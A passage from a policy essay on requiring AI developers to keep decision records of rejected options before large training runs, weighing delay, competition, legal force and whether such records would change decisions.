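Reviewers could also ask a model to write the best possible case for each rejected option. If the case for having no filter reads as well as the case for the filter, reviewers can't use the quality of the writing to choose between them and should base their decision on the figures.

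These checks make it harder to invent reasons but don't prevent it. A manager who has privately decided against filtering could still commission honest-looking experiments with a badly designed filter. Detecting this would require someone with enough expertise to notice that the filter was poor.

### Delay and competition

A company that stops to compare options may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI says that its autumn pause hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". Donald Trump has argued for milder rules because of the risk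 that China will catch up.

The records themselves should cause little delay. A team could write the data-filtering record while it prepares the dataset, and the regulator's ten working days could overlap with this work. The serious delays would come when a review finds that the company should change its plans, which is also when the requirement does some good.

Investors may be more tolerant than companies fear. According to Gupta, Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced the delay, although it made other announcements that day and one day's trading is weak evidence.

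Common rules would remove much of the disadvantage among the companies they cover, and OpenAI gives this as a reason for shared standards. The rules would not bind a developer that operates entirely abroad. A government could require records from anyone who sells a model in its territory, as the EU does with technical documentation, but it could not easily check records kept in China. Amodei would use export controls on chips and chip-making equipment to preserve the American lead, so that American companies could be more careful without falling behind. If that lead disappeared, governments would probably come under pressure to drop the longer hold points first. The records would still be worth keeping, because they take so little time.

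### Feasibility, legal force and effect

Whether developers could keep such records, whether a law could make them, and whether the records would change any decisions are separate questions.

Developers could almost certainly keep the required decision records. Six compulsory records for each large training run would be a light burden compared with the 500 or more documents that Rolls-Royce SMR agreed to submit in one step of the Generic Design Assessment (GDA). OpenAI already writes safety cases and dissent reports, and the other technology needed is ordinary. It would be harder to find people outside the companies who understand training well enough to judge the records.

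A law could also require decision records. The EU already requires a rationale for key design choices, and would mainly have to add rejected options and a deadline. In the United States, Lehane says that OpenAI wants mandatory national rules based on capability, and Amodei wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Neither has asked for records of rejected options, and any bill has to get past a president who warns that strict rules could slow American progress. Some legislators think such rules are too weak, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Even a successful law could punish only missing, late or altered records, and could not make anyone record their real reasons.

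Records are much less certain to change decisions. Buhl and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay show that companies sometimes change their plans for safety reasons. But OpenAI was responding to test results for a finished model, and Anthropic has not published the options it compared before choosing to wait.

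A developer could cheaply test on its smaller decisions whether writing the record first leads to better choices. It would randomly assign teams to write the record either before or after making a choice. Outside experts, without knowing when each record was written, would then judge whether each team had picked the safest reasonably practicable option. If writing the record first led to no better choices over 100 or so decisions, the requirement would have to rely mainly on hold points and outside reviewers.
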